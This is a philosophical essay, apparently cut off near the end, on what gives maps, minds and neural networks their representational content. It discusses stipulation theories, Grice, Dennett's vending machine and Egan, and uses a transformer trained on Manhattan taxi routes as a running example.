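# Stipulation, causation and the content of minds and AI systems

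## What it means for something to have content

A representation is something that stands for something else. Road signs, sentences, photographs and memories are all representations, and philosophers call their property of being about something intentionality. The content of a representation is what it is about and how it presents that thing as being. A representation can be accurate or inaccurate because it has content. Modern discussion usually begins with Franz Brentano, who claimed in 1874 that mental phenomena have intentionality and physical phenomena do not. Most recent theorists think he was wrong, since they take thinking to be something a physical brain does, and they have tried to explain how a physical thing could be about anything. The same question now comes up for artificial neural networks, because researchers describe states inside them as representing streets or positions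 in a game.

A printed street map, a resident's belief and a navigation network can all be about Manhattan. The map has a legend, on which blue stands for water and a star for a subway station. The resident believes that Broadway cuts across the grid at an angle. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) turned taxi rides into strings of symbols (an origin, a destination, then turns such as "N" or "SW") and trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next turn. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined one of these networks, which had learned from random walks through the same streets, and found internal states that track which intersection the taxi has reached.

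It seems easy to say what makes the map about Manhattan. Somebody made it as a map of Manhattan, and the legend records what the maker decided each mark would stand for. Nobody wrote a legend for the resident's belief, but it is still about Broadway, and would be even if she moved to Lisbon and never saw the street again. The network is harder to classify. People chose the symbols in its training data and know which corner each one names, but the patterns of activity inside it came out of training, and nobody chose what they would stand for.

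### Aboutness and accuracy

A content's vehicle is the physical thing that carries it, such as the ink on the map, a pattern of neural firing in the resident's head, or a vector of activations (a list of numbers) in the network. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) explains that the word is useful because it lets us discuss the carrier without deciding which content it has, or whether it has any.

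Reference is the relation between a representation and the thing, kind or property it stands for. It is narrower than content. "Sixth Avenue" and "Avenue of the Americas" are two names for one street, and a visitor may believe she is on Sixth Avenue while denying that she is on the Avenue of the Americas. On the usual view, her two thoughts refer to the same street but differ in content. Gottlob Frege raised this puzzle in 1892, and the stock example, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, uses two names for Venus. A representation can also have content without referring to anything. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the example of "Zeus", a name that purports to refer to somebody but doesn't. A map of Atlantis also has content but no referent.

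Intentionality means being about something and, despite its name, has no special connection to doing things on purpose. An intention to walk to Harlem is a mental state that is about something, but so is a fear of Harlem or a belief about its rents.

Something can be about a thing without representing it accurately. A map of Paris that puts the Louvre on the Left Bank is still a map of Paris, and the Louvre is in the wrong place only because the map is about Paris. If a novelist had drawn the same lines as the plan of an invented city, they would contain no mistake. Callender and Cohen make the general point in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation* that the question of whether one thing represents another comes before the question of whether it does so truly.

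The argument over the Manhattan network is about how accurate its map is. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by their models' turns, found that it bore little resemblance to the real one, and concluded that the models' picture of the city was incoherent. Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the network and disagreed. At one layer they could read off the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections they tested, and they traced the illegal turns to the network losing track of the taxi's position on a good map. Beckmann and colleagues have the better evidence, because a bad map and a good map used badly can produce the same behaviour. But a mismatch with Manhattan is an error only if the network's states are about Manhattan, and how well they match the city does not establish that.

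Beckmann and colleagues touch on the prior question when they suggest that the network meets two conditions from the philosophical literature. The first is that the relations among its internal states mirror the relations among the streets, and the second is that the network uses those states to choose its moves. A theory of content has to settle whether meeting these conditions is enough to give a state content.

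### Why any content, and why this one

A theory of content has to explain two things. The first is why a state has content at all, which Martínez calls the representational status question. River pebbles are not about anything, and presumably neither is the colour of a neuron, but some activity in the visual system very probably is about something. The second, the content question, is why a state that has content has that content and not some other. For example, certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is at a particular spot, and most researchers hold that the firing represents the place. If they are right, the theory has to explain why the firing doesn't represent the day of the week or the smell of that corner of the box.

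We can sometimes tell that something has content without knowing what the content is. For example, an archaeologist may be confident that the marks on a tablet in an undeciphered script mean something, but have no idea what. The analogy is rough, because she is trying to find out what the marks mean, whereas the philosophical problem is what makes them mean it. There can also be an obvious candidate for what something would represent, even if it represents nothing. The number of rings in a tree stump goes with the age of the tree, so if the rings represented anything, the tree's age would be the obvious candidate. Yet nothing in the tree reads the rings, and Martínez reports the view that they therefore represent nothing to the tree itself, however useful they are to a forester.

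Philosophers have worked more on what content a state has than on whether it has any, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). This matters for neural networks because a theory that selects the best candidate content for every state will assign content even to states that have none, unless something else has already excluded them.

### Derived and original content

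The map's content is derived, meaning that it depends on other things that have content, namely the thoughts and decisions of the people who made it and use it. On one natural interpretation, described in Ryder's (2009) *Problems of representation II*, a thermometer is similar. The height of the alcohol depends on the temperature and also on whether the glass has a hole in it, and it is the user who takes the height to be a reading of the temperature alone. Original content does not depend on any other contentful state. If all content were derived, each case would depend on another, so most philosophers suppose that some content must be original, and they usually look for it in the mind.

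Calling content "derived" does not mean that it is second-rate or unreal. A sentence in a newspaper has its content because of what people think and intend, and it can still be false and libellous. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects a sharp distinction between derived and original intentionality because, he argues, natural selection produced the supposedly original intentionality of minds.

"Original" also differs in meaning from "naturalistic", though writers often discuss the two together. A naturalistic account explains content in terms that do not mention meaning, reference or intention. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, asks for explanatory connections between content and properties that are "non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative". He adds that content must supervene on the physical, or at least be compatible with supervening on it. If content supervenes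 on the physical, there can be no difference in content without some physical difference. This does not require content to be reducible to the physical. Many sciences use properties that nobody can define in the terms of basic physics, and Shea allows that some kinds of content may be like that.

The ban on normative terms is perhaps the hardest part to satisfy. We call beliefs correct and incorrect, and it is not obvious how causal facts could make anything incorrect. Still, the general ambition is widespread. Segal's *Keep Making Sense* quotes Jerry Fodor's formulation of it, which is the best known: "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else."

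One can believe in original content and reject the ambition to explain it in naturalistic terms. Brentano, as philosophers usually read him, thought that the mind's intentionality was original and could not be explained in other terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes a current family of theories on which the basic kind of aboutness is grounded in conscious experience and every other kind derives from it at least in part. A defender of such a theory has said where original content is found, but she has a naturalistic account of it only if she can also explain consciousness in naturalistic terms.

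### Three tests for an account of content

Proposals about the source of content are numerous, and most sound plausible when one first hears them. Three tests help to sort them.

An account of content has to allow for misrepresentation, in which a state represents something as being a way it is not. This requirement rules out the simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose that cats usually cause Joan to believe that a cat is present, and that one evening a small fox does. We want to call her belief false. On the simple theory, however, the fox is now among the causes of beliefs of that type, so the belief has the content "a cat or a small fox is present" and is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which sets out this case, anything that would be an error on this theory stops being one when it occurs. This is an instance of the disjunction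 problem, named for the "or" that the theory wrongly adds to the content.

An account must also yield determinate content, meaning a single content rather than several that fit the facts equally well. The needle of a car's fuel gauge varies with the amount of fuel in the tank and with the current in the wire behind the dashboard. If the needle's content were whatever it varies with, the needle would be as much about the wire as about the fuel. Ryder argues for the further constraint that an account should not imply that we are usually radically mistaken about what we and other people think, unless it convincingly explains how we came to be so wrong. Ryder's example is an absurd theory on which every thought has the same content, for instance that Bozo is a clown. This theory makes content determinate but fails the further constraint. So the single content that a theory assigns should usually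 be the one we would ordinarily ascribe.

Finally, an account of original content must not presuppose content, though it can be hard to see when one does. Fred Dretske's careful 1981 definition of what it is for one state to indicate another referred to background knowledge. Knowledge is itself about things, so he had to revise the definition before he could base a theory of content on it. Ryder describes a subtler form of the mistake. A theory on which a state represents whatever it responds to in good conditions has to specify which conditions are good. Recognising a tuba may take bright light, while recognising a star takes darkness. If the theorist can choose the conditions only by first checking whether the state is about tubas or stars, the theory presupposes the content it was meant to explain.

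The printed map can misrepresent. Suppose the printer put the star for Grand Central five blocks too far south. The label and the legend establish that the star stands for that station, and its position on the sheet presents the station as being somewhere it is not, so the map is wrong. Now suppose a wet cup left a brown ring on Fifth Avenue, where there is no roundabout. The ring would not misrepresent the street as having one, because the ring does not represent anything.

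The blue band on the left stands for the Hudson, and not for the riverbed or the strip of empty space above the water, because the maker decided that blue stands for water on a map of this city. The band's shape can't settle this, because all three have the same outline. Similarity of structure is generally too easy to find, and Shea notes that a mere match of this kind between representations and the things represented is an "extremely undemanding" condition. The part of the map that shows a regular grid of streets would fit many other grids about equally well, including a sheet of graph paper, and the maker's decision to map this city rules those out. The map's content can therefore be no more determinate than the maker's decision. If neither the maker nor any convention she relied on settled whether a star marks the station entrance or the platforms underneath, there is no fact about which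 one it marks.

The map plainly fails on presupposition, because the explanation of its content relies on things that already have content. The legend consists of words, and the decision it records is a thought about water. This is harmless for the map, whose content didn't need to be original, but it would make the explanation useless as an account of all content. Ryder warns that explaining our own mental states in the same way threatens an infinite regress.

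Stipulation (deciding that one thing is to stand for another) is compatible with naturalism. A philosopher can hold that maps get their content by stipulation and that the thoughts behind the stipulation get theirs in some naturalistic way, perhaps from causes or biological functions. Callender and Cohen combine the two in this way. Shea likewise assumes that the content of language depends at least partly on its users' thoughts, though he mentions others, including Ruth Millikan and Brian Skyrms, who have tried to derive the content of utterances directly from how speakers and listeners are disposed to behave.

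The navigation network does not fit neatly on either side of this division. Beckmann and colleagues identified its state for a given corner by averaging its activations over the moments when, according to their own records, the taxi was there, so the state's label came from the researchers. But in 200 trials they also replaced the state for the taxi's actual corner with the state for another corner, which was also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93% of these trials, the network's next move was the right one for the substituted corner. With states for random corners, the figure was 8%. So the state affects the network's moves, whatever anyone calls it. It remains open whether this makes the state about a corner in New York, or only about a position in a pattern of symbols that people have matched to New York.

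## How stipulation gives a map its content

Philosophers of science disagree about what makes a scientific model stand for its target, the part of the world it is a model of. Some think the model has to resemble the target. Others think it has to share the target's structure or allow people to draw inferences about it. Callender and Cohen (2006) argued that a model stands for its target because somebody stipulates that it does, and that none of these other conditions is necessary. They explained drawings and prearranged signals the same way.

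Callender and Cohen explain the content of models, drawings and the like in two stages. They first trace it to the content of a more basic group of representations, which they take to be mental states. A separate theory must then explain how mental states get their content, since mental states don't derive it from other representations. Callender and Cohen call this approach General Griceanism, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who tried to explain what people mean by their words in terms of what they intend and believe.

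One of their reasons for treating the content of models as derived is that scientists can represent the same thing in many ways. A geologist can draw a fault line, describe it in a sentence or think about it, and it would be a strange coincidence if these were unrelated. This argument shows that the representations are connected, but not which comes first. The order is easier to see for maps, since people could think about rivers before anybody drew a map of one.

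### Grice's account of speaker meaning

Grice distinguished natural from nonnatural meaning. Dark clouds mean rain in the natural sense, so if it doesn't rain, they didn't mean rain after all. A man's gesture may mean in the nonnatural sense that he is fed up, and it can mean this even if he isn't. Maps also have nonnatural meaning, because they can be wrong.

His account of nonnatural meaning has roughly this form:

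A speaker S means that p by an utterance U if and only if there is some hearer H such that S produces U intending, in a certain way, to get H to believe that p.

A full theory must specify what "in a certain way" means. *True Griceanism* (Ruyant 2021) sets out Grice's account, on which the speaker must intend (a) that the hearer will come to believe that p, (b) that the hearer will recognise intention (a), and (c) that this recognition will cause the belief.

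Grice used a story about a groan to show why (b) and (c) are needed. Suppose a woman fakes a groan so that her companion will think she is in pain. Her plan works only if he doesn't notice what she is doing, so she is tricking him and hasn't told him anything. Now suppose she makes it obvious that the groan is deliberate, and wants him to conclude that she is in pain because he sees that she is trying to tell him so. She is now communicating with him, and it no longer matters much whether the noise resembles a real groan. Any sign would do if the two of them had stipulated beforehand what it meant.

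Critics have found cases that don't fit the account, such as a confession to somebody who already knows the truth, or words a person uses only in her own thinking. But Callender and Cohen need only the account's general idea, that a sign can get its content from the mental states of the people who produce it and respond to it.

### Lanterns, salt shakers and a street map

Their main example is the signal from which Paul Revere learned, at the start of the American Revolution, how the British troops were coming. They admit taking the history from Longfellow's poem. Revere and his friend Joseph Warren agreed on a code, in which one lantern in the belfry of Boston's North Church would stand for an approach by land and two for an approach by sea. Warren found out that the British were coming by sea and hung two lanterns, intending Revere to believe it. The code worked even though two lanterns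 don't look like a fleet. If Warren had hung one lantern by mistake, Revere would have believed that the British were coming by land. The lantern would have misrepresented the situation, so the account allows for error.

Callender and Cohen claim that almost anything can stand for almost anything. A salt shaker on the dinner table can stand for Madagascar if you stipulate that it does, and you can then push it forward to answer someone who asks for your favourite land mass. Your left hand can stand for the family cat, or for the fact that the cat is on the mat.

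The lanterns stood for a supposed fact, so they could be wrong. The salt shaker stands only for a thing, the island of Madagascar. It doesn't represent Madagascar as being large or small or in any particular place, so by itself it can be neither accurate nor inaccurate.

Winther reports in *Models and Maps* that the geographer John Andrews collected 321 definitions of "map" published between 1649 and 1996. The most common one defines a map as a representation, in a plane, of all or part of the earth's surface. This definition classifies maps well enough, but it doesn't explain what makes a sheet of paper a representation.

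The maker of the printed map of Manhattan decided which city it was a map of and what each mark in its legend would stand for, so that a star, for example, stood for a subway station. She also chose a projection, which is a rule that assigns a point on the paper to each point on the ground. A city is small enough to treat as flat, so her rule is little more than a scale and an orientation. Suppose one centimetre on the paper stands for 400 metres.

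The map now has a great deal of content that its maker never decided on. If two stars are five centimetres apart, the map presents the two stations as two kilometres apart in a straight line. If there are 150 stars, there are 150 × 149 / 2 = 11,175 pairs of stations, and the map presents each pair as a particular distance apart. The maker probably never thought about most of these distances. They follow from where she put the stars and from her stipulations about what a star stands for and how positions on the paper correspond to positions in the city. One misplaced star can therefore make as many as 149 of the distances wrong.

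Her decisions also have to settle which features of the ink count. At this scale, a line one millimetre wide would correspond to a street forty metres across, and few streets in Manhattan are that wide. Readers don't conclude that the map is wrong about street widths, because they know that line width on such a map isn't meant to be to scale. They can't learn this from the ink, and the maker may not have told them either, since she relied on habits that mapmakers and readers already shared. It would therefore be artificial to trace all of the map's content to one person on one afternoon.

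Surveying gives the mapmaker good reason to put a star in one place rather than another. It therefore affects how accurate the map is, but not which city it is a map of.

This account assumes that the mapmaker can already think about water, stations and Manhattan. Callender and Cohen acknowledge this, calling the step from signals to minds a "relatively trivial trade of one problem for another". They think the hard part is explaining how mental states represent, and there "it won't do to push the problem back a step". They mention several existing theories, including ones based on information and on biological function, but do not choose among them. They argue that everybody needs a theory of mental content anyway, so an account of maps that relies on one requires nothing extra. That seems fair, but their explanation of maps still depends on a theory that nobody has yet established.

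### Whether stipulation is enough

Critics have mostly attacked the supposedly easy part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) calls it Stipulative Fiat, the claim that a model M represents a target T if and only if a user of the model stipulates that M represents T.

One objection comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Humpty Dumpty says that by "glory" he means "a nice knock-down argument". Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in *Models and Representation*, point out that the word doesn't seem to mean this, whatever he stipulates, although it could have in another language. They add that philosophers have had to add further conditions even for words like "this" and "that", whose reference a speaker's intention might seem most likely to settle. So they doubt that a bare intention can establish even denotation, the simple relation between a name and its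 bearer.

This objection is strongest when the sign already has a public use that conflicts with the private decision. If our mapmaker had privately decided that blue would stand for parkland, but had printed a legend on which it stands for water, blue on her map would stand for water. The objection is weaker for the lanterns, because both parties had agreed to the code and belfry lanterns had no established use that conflicted with it. The salt shaker falls somewhere between these cases. Callender and Cohen admit that the trick works better if your dinner companion knows what you have stipulated, but they say that otherwise you have merely failed to communicate, and the shaker still stands for Madagascar. It may do so for you, but it is much less clear that it does for anyone else at the table, and Stipulative Fiat doesn't distinguish between the two.

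The other main objection is that we can't learn anything about Madagascar, such as its length, by examining a salt shaker. We can, however, measure a map and form beliefs about the city. Philosophers call this surrogative reasoning, since we examine one thing as a surrogate for another. Frigg and Nguyen conclude that Stipulative Fiat leaves out the most important thing that models and maps do.

Callender and Cohen had anticipated this complaint. They argue that whether something is useful as a representation is a pragmatic question, separate from whether it represents at all. A raised right hand is a useful map of Michigan because the two have similar shapes. A left hand could also represent Michigan, but it would be a poor choice. Jellyfish could represent things too, but scientists avoid using live ones as models because they sting. Frigg and Nguyen answer that even if surrogative reasoning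 is only a pragmatic matter, somebody still has to explain how it works.

The pragmatic reply is right about reference, since a map of Manhattan that was too smudged to use would still be a map of Manhattan. But the map, unlike the shaker, presents its territory as being a certain way. This is a difference in content, not only in usefulness, and a theory of content ought to explain it.

Stipulation can explain more of the difference than the critics allow. Suppose the pepper mill stands for Mozambique and the salt shaker, to its right, stands for Madagascar. A diner might infer that Madagascar lies to the east of Mozambique, which is true. Frigg and Nguyen object that this inference relies on a relation between positions on the table and positions on the globe, and so goes beyond mere stipulation. But the diners could stipulate that relation too, by agreeing that right stands for east. This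 would make the table a crude map. The diners would not have stipulated where the shaker is, just as the mapmaker didn't stipulate 11,175 distances. People therefore need to stipulate more than "this stands for that". They also have to settle rules for interpreting the vehicle, and the vehicle's own features then determine what it presents as true.

Purely conventional signs can also be informative. The philosopher Chuang Liu, whose objection Ruyant discusses, contrasts symbols such as stop signs and airline logos, which only call something to mind, with maps and models, which let us find out about their targets. But Revere learned something important from the lanterns, whose meaning was purely conventional, because Warren chose their number according to what he had learned about the British. Still, Revere could learn only what Warren already believed, whereas a map's reader can learn something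 the mapmaker never thought of.

### Ruyant on use and shared status

Ruyant thinks that Callender and Cohen can't say whose stipulation counts in cases like the blue parkland, because they took over only half of Grice's theory. They use his schema for speaker meaning, which concerns what somebody means on a particular occasion. Grice had a separate account of what words mean in a language, on which a word's meaning is roughly the use that is generally best for speakers to make of it. Humpty Dumpty may mean a knock-down argument by "glory", but the word doesn't mean that in English.

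Ruyant extends the distinction to maps and models. In *Two senses of representation in science* (2024), he says that a person uses a vehicle to represent something if she applies rules to the vehicle to form beliefs about that thing, and accepts that doing so is a reliable way of gaining knowledge about it. For example, she counts the circles along a line on a metro map to find out how many stations there are between the university and the opera. The method need not actually be reliable, so a superstitious man who reads lottery results in his coffee grounds is also using the grounds to represent the lottery.

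The other half of the account concerns status. A kind of vehicle represents a kind of thing in a community if the community considers it appropriate to use the vehicle to represent that thing. Ruyant's example is a woman who finds her way around New York with a map of Mexico City and, by luck, reaches her destination. It seems wrong to say that her map represents New York, but also wrong to deny that she is using it to represent New York. On his account, she uses the map to represent New York, but it has the status of a map of Mexico City because that is the city people ought to use it for.

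This answers both Humpty Dumpty and the philosopher Brandon Boesch's objection that what a scientific model represents depends on its history and its reception among scientists, not on what any one of them decides. Ruyant notes that the same is true of symbols. A dove stands for peace regardless of what you or I stipulate.

However, the account introduces norms, and Ruyant doesn't say in general what makes a use appropriate. He suggests that when I sketch the way to my house, my own stipulation may determine this, while a scientific model probably also has to fit accepted theory and serve the aims of science. He describes the social values in Grice's account as irreducible. Anyone who wants a naturalistic account of all content, without normative terms, would eventually have to explain those values. The map's content still depends on minds, since a community considers a use appropriate only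 if its members have certain attitudes.

### Frigg and Nguyen's four conditions

Ruyant's account helps to settle which city a map is about. Frigg and Nguyen are more concerned with how a map or model presents its target. They start from Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin's work on art. A caricature may denote Churchill and present him as a bulldog, and on their view a model likewise denotes its target and presents it as being a certain way. They call their account DEKI, after its four requirements: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. Nguyen and Frigg (2021) apply it to cartography in *Maps, Models, and Representation* and argue that maps and models represent in the same way.

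On a wall map of the world in the Mercator projection, Greenland looks about as big as Africa. The map denotes the earth's surface, and parts of the map denote parts of that surface. One patch, for instance, denotes Greenland. Frigg and Nguyen mostly leave the question of how denotation comes about to the philosophy of language, though they suggest that models often get their denotation from the words that accompany them. On the wall map, those words could be the printed names.

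An object exemplifies a property when it has that property and also serves as a sign of it. A paint chip on a sample card exemplifies its colour but not its shape, although it has both. Likewise, the map exemplifies the outlines and positions of its patches but not the thickness of its paper. The map doesn't literally have all the properties that matter, since its blue areas are not wet. Frigg and Nguyen therefore start with an interpretation. Their example is a hydraulic machine that the economists Phillips and Newlyn built as a model of an economy. The machine's tanks and pipes have economic properties under a rule that a given volume of water counts as a given amount of money. Similarly, blue areas count as water under the map's interpretation.

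Keying-up connects the properties that the map exemplifies with those that its users are to attribute to the world. On a map of the London Underground, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the key pairs colours with lines. The Mercator map needs a more mathematical key, because its scale changes with latitude. If one centimetre at the equator stands for a ground distance s, then a short line of d centimetres at latitude φ stands for a ground distance of

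d × s × cos φ.

At 60 degrees north, the cosine of the latitude is one half, so a centimetre on a Mercator map represents half as much ground there as at the equator, and a square centimetre represents a quarter as much. Most of Greenland lies further north, where the map enlarges areas even more. Africa is about fourteen times larger than Greenland.

The last condition, imputation, is that these properties are attributed to the target. Frigg and Nguyen say we can analyse this step as a stipulation by the person who uses the representation. Stipulating that the target has these properties doesn't guarantee that it does, so the map can still be wrong.

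These conditions let us distinguish two mistakes that look alike. A child who measures the wall map with a ruler and concludes that Greenland is as large as Africa has used the wrong key, and the map is not at fault. If the printer left out an island, the map itself misrepresents the earth. The conditions also explain why the salt shaker at best denotes Madagascar, since no key turns any of its properties into claims about the island. The map of Atlantis has a key but no target to denote.

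According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord argue that the account can't distinguish justified inferences about a target from unjustified ones. This is a serious objection if the aim is to explain how models give us knowledge, but it matters less for content, because a map can present a city as having a canal whether or not anyone would be justified in believing that it has one.

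### Why the dependence on minds remains

In both repairs, people make decisions at nearly every step. Whether the right key for the Mercator map is the one with the cosine or the child's ruler-and-paper key depends on the mapmaker's choice of projection and on what readers can be expected to know, not on anything in the ink. On Ruyant's account, the map's users and their community play a similar role.

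Frigg and Nguyen point out that General Griceanism requires only some explanation of how derived representations depend on fundamental ones. A bare act of stipulation is just one candidate, and the dependence can remain even if that explanation fails. They think that many recent theories of scientific representation fall under General Griceanism, because these theories appeal to what the users of models intend.

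This dependence doesn't require anyone to be thinking about the map now. A town plan may lie forgotten in an archive long after its maker and all its readers have died, and most of us would say it is still a plan of that town. Earlier decisions and customs can explain how it remains one.

Kareem Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, put inference before content. For them, a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. They discuss the obvious worry that their conditions tacitly include some notion of representation. One condition is that the model's elements have been interpreted appropriately during an inquiry about the target. If interpreting an element means taking it to stand for something, then their account also relies on people who can already think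 about the target.

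## Whether stipulation can give thoughts their content

The mapmaker could decide what blue would stand for because she could already think about water. Her thought about water had content too. Most philosophers think, because of a short regress argument, that not every thought can get its content from someone deciding what it will be about.

### The regress argument

Let V be a vehicle, such as a blue patch or a pattern of neural firing, and let T be what it stands for.

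1. Nobody can stipulate that V stands for T without being in a mental state that is about V and T.
2. Suppose that all content comes from stipulation. Then the state mentioned in premise 1 has its content because of a further stipulation.
3. By premise 1, the further stipulation requires a further contentful state, which by premise 2 requires yet another stipulation, and so on.
4. A chain of this kind can't give anything its content if it goes on forever or loops back on itself.
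5. Therefore, some content does not come from stipulation.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. A diner who has never heard of Madagascar, and has no other way of thinking about it, cannot stipulate that a salt shaker stands for that island. Signs can also acquire a meaning without anyone deciding on it, as when two flatmates drift into a habit of knocking on the wall when dinner is ready. But the knock didn't get its meaning by stipulation, so it isn't a counterexample to the premise.

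The argument depends more on premise 4. One reason to accept it is that people live for a finite time and can't have made infinitely many decisions before their first thought. But an infinite chain wouldn't help even someone who had the time, because each state in it has content only if the next one does, so the chain doesn't explain why any of them has content. Similarly, if each person in a row can lend a dollar only after borrowing one from the next person, adding more people doesn't supply a dollar to lend.

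A loop fails for a similar reason. Suppose Ann's thought is about water because Bob decided it would be, and Bob's decision is about Ann's thought because Ann decided it would be. Each decision can get its content only if the other already has content. Some philosophers think a person's thoughts get their contents together, as parts of a system, but they don't think anyone decides what those contents will be.

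The argument proves only that not all content is stipulated, so some mental content could still be. Someone using a memory technique might decide that a mental image of a swan will stand for the number two. The image would then have stipulated content, just as the lanterns in Boston did. The argument requires only that she can already think about swans and numbers.

The argument also does not prove that the unstipulated content has a naturalistic explanation. Brentano thought there was no such explanation, and he could accept every step. That content might also be vague, or depend on the thinker's surroundings and history.

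The conclusion doesn't mention original content. Stipulation is only one way that states with content can give content to something else, and the flatmates' habit is another. To reach a conclusion about original content, we have to replace "stipulated" with "derived" throughout the argument. Premise 1 then becomes true by definition, and premise 4 has to rule out endless chains and loops of every kind of dependence. This makes premise 4 a stronger claim, though I know of no theory on which it is clearly false. Both versions of the argument assume that some things have content.

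### Nobody reads the map in the brain

Neuroscientists describe the firing of the location-sensitive cells in a rat's hippocampus as a map. They know which cell goes with which corner because they recorded from the cells while watching the rat. The rat has no such record. If another part of its brain read the map, we would still have to explain how that part can think about corners. Philosophers call this imaginary reader a homunculus, or little man. If the homunculus needs a map of his own, that map needs another homunculus to read it.

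In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Frances Egan (2018) points out that something in the brain has to use its representations, since stored information is of little use by itself. But the process that "reads" the information can't involve understanding, or we'd be explaining our ability to represent things by assuming it. Egan follows Fodor in holding that computational processes respond only to the formal properties of a representation, such as the shape of a symbol, not to its meaning.

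Dennett has suggested that talk of little men in the head is harmless as long as each one does a simpler job than the whole person and a machine could do the simplest jobs. This ends the regress of readers, but it also leaves nobody in the head who could stipulate anything, because a mechanism that responds only to shapes cannot decide that a cell's firing will stand for a corner. So if something like stipulation fixes the contents of our minds, either it comes from outside the head or the thinker does it herself, using thoughts that already have content.

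### Dennett's coin detector

Dennett looks outside. He denies that there is any original intentionality, and he begins with a vending machine.

The machine in Dennett's example accepts American quarters. Inserting one puts the machine into a physical state he calls Q, which we may describe as meaning that a quarter has arrived. Some worthless metal slugs also put the machine into Q, and we call those cases mistakes. Nothing inside the machine makes them mistakes, since the right kind of slug produces Q as reliably as a quarter does. The machine is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters-or-slugs, only because the people who design, own and use it want it to detect quarters.

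Suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas. Dennett reports that a rare-coin expert assured him that standard vending machines could not distinguish quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from American quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine works exactly as before, but the American quarter is now a slug, as the balboa was in the United States, and accepting one is a mistake. Accepting a worthless metal disc, unlike accepting either coin, is a mistake in both countries.

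Dennett thinks the meaning of the machine's first acceptance of a balboa depends on how the machine got there. If the owner of the local Pepsi franchise chose it for its ability to detect balboas, that acceptance is correct, because detecting balboas is now the machine's function. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although later ones may mean that a balboa has arrived, once somebody has noticed how useful the machine is and put it to work. There may be a period in which no fact settles whether they mean this.

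Most philosophers would agree with this, since the machine is an artefact and its content is derived. They disagree with Dennett when he treats people in the same way. Suppose Jones is used to horses, and we secretly take him to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to another species. When he looks at one, does he mistakenly believe that he sees a horse, or correctly believe that he sees one of the local animals? Fodor, Searle and Dretske, among others, think there is a fact about what Jones believes, even if we can't discover it. Dennett thinks the case is no different from the machine's first day in Panama, and that there is no deeper fact beyond the facts about function and use.

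Dennett supports this with a story about a robot. You want to live to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen in a capsule and build a robot to carry the capsule about and keep it safe. The robot must find energy and avoid danger for four hundred years without your help. However clever its plans are, they exist to serve your interests, and it is natural to say that their content derives from you. Dennett thinks that we stand in the same relation to our genes. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay 2006) quotes him calling us "survival machines for genes" and saying that our intentionality derives from that of natural selection. On this view, a shopping list in the head has derived content, just as one on paper does.

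The comparison with natural selection fails on the point that matters for stipulation, because the franchise owner in Panama can think about balboas. She wants a machine that accepts them and picks this one because she believes it will. Natural selection involves no such thoughts. Some ancestors of today's frogs had visual systems that helped them catch flies, and they left more offspring. The frogs may have had to think about flies, but no one else did. Nanay likewise contrasts natural selection with a computer programmer, who has a plan before the program exists, and adds that most biologists would be scandalised to hear of "the intentionality of natural selection".

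Dennett knows that selection has no foresight. In *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, he takes up a nineteenth-century critic's complaint that, according to Darwin, one can make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it, and he thinks this is exactly Darwin's achievement. But if selection can make things without knowledge, it can also make them without stipulation. Any content it gives us would not depend on another contentful state, so it would be original in the sense used here, even though it had a history.

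Nanay allows that the lack of a plan might not matter to Dennett. According to Nanay, Dennett needs selection to explain our intentionality in the same way that a programmer's design explains a computer's. Even this is controversial, because the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober argues that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has a useful trait because a mutation arose in her mother and she inherited it. Her uncle lacked the trait and died young. His death is an instance of selection, but it seems to have nothing to do with why she has the trait. Karen Neander replies that selection can help to explain traits when it accumulates changes over many generations. Nanay also notes that Dennett could make do with an explanation of why intentionality is common in the human population, whether or not selection explains why a particular individual has it.

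Even if Neander is right, it wouldn't follow that our content is derived, because an outside process can explain why something has content without having any content to pass on. Nanay himself treats an external explanation as necessary for derived intentionality but not sufficient. Dennett could answer that selection's purposes are as real as ours. But if they are real only in the sense that describing selection as having purposes is useful and accurate, our thoughts don't seem able to borrow their content from them.

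None of this refutes Dennett's claim about Jones. The regress argument doesn't show that original content is always determinate, and Dennett may be right that there is sometimes no fact about what a person believes. His claim that the content of our thoughts is derived is the weaker part of his position. He could drop it and still hold that functions fix the content of both minds and machines, to the extent that anything does.

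### Egan's gloss and the scientists who write it

Cognitive scientists constantly assign contents to brain states. Egan thinks these contents belong to an informal commentary on the science, which she calls an intentional gloss. A gloss is like a legend that someone writes for a map found in nature. It has to fit the facts about the map more closely than a mapmaker's legend does.

Egan distinguishes two kinds of content. Suppose a device adds. We can pair its physical states with numbers so that whenever it goes into the states paired with n and m, this causes it to go into the state paired with n + m. She calls these numbers the states' mathematical content. They characterise what the device does wherever it is. *How to Think about Mental Content* illustrates this with a theory of how the brain guides a reaching hand by subtracting one vector (a distance and direction) from another. A sailor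 who knew where his ship and a buried treasure lay in relation to his home port could do the same subtraction to plot his course.

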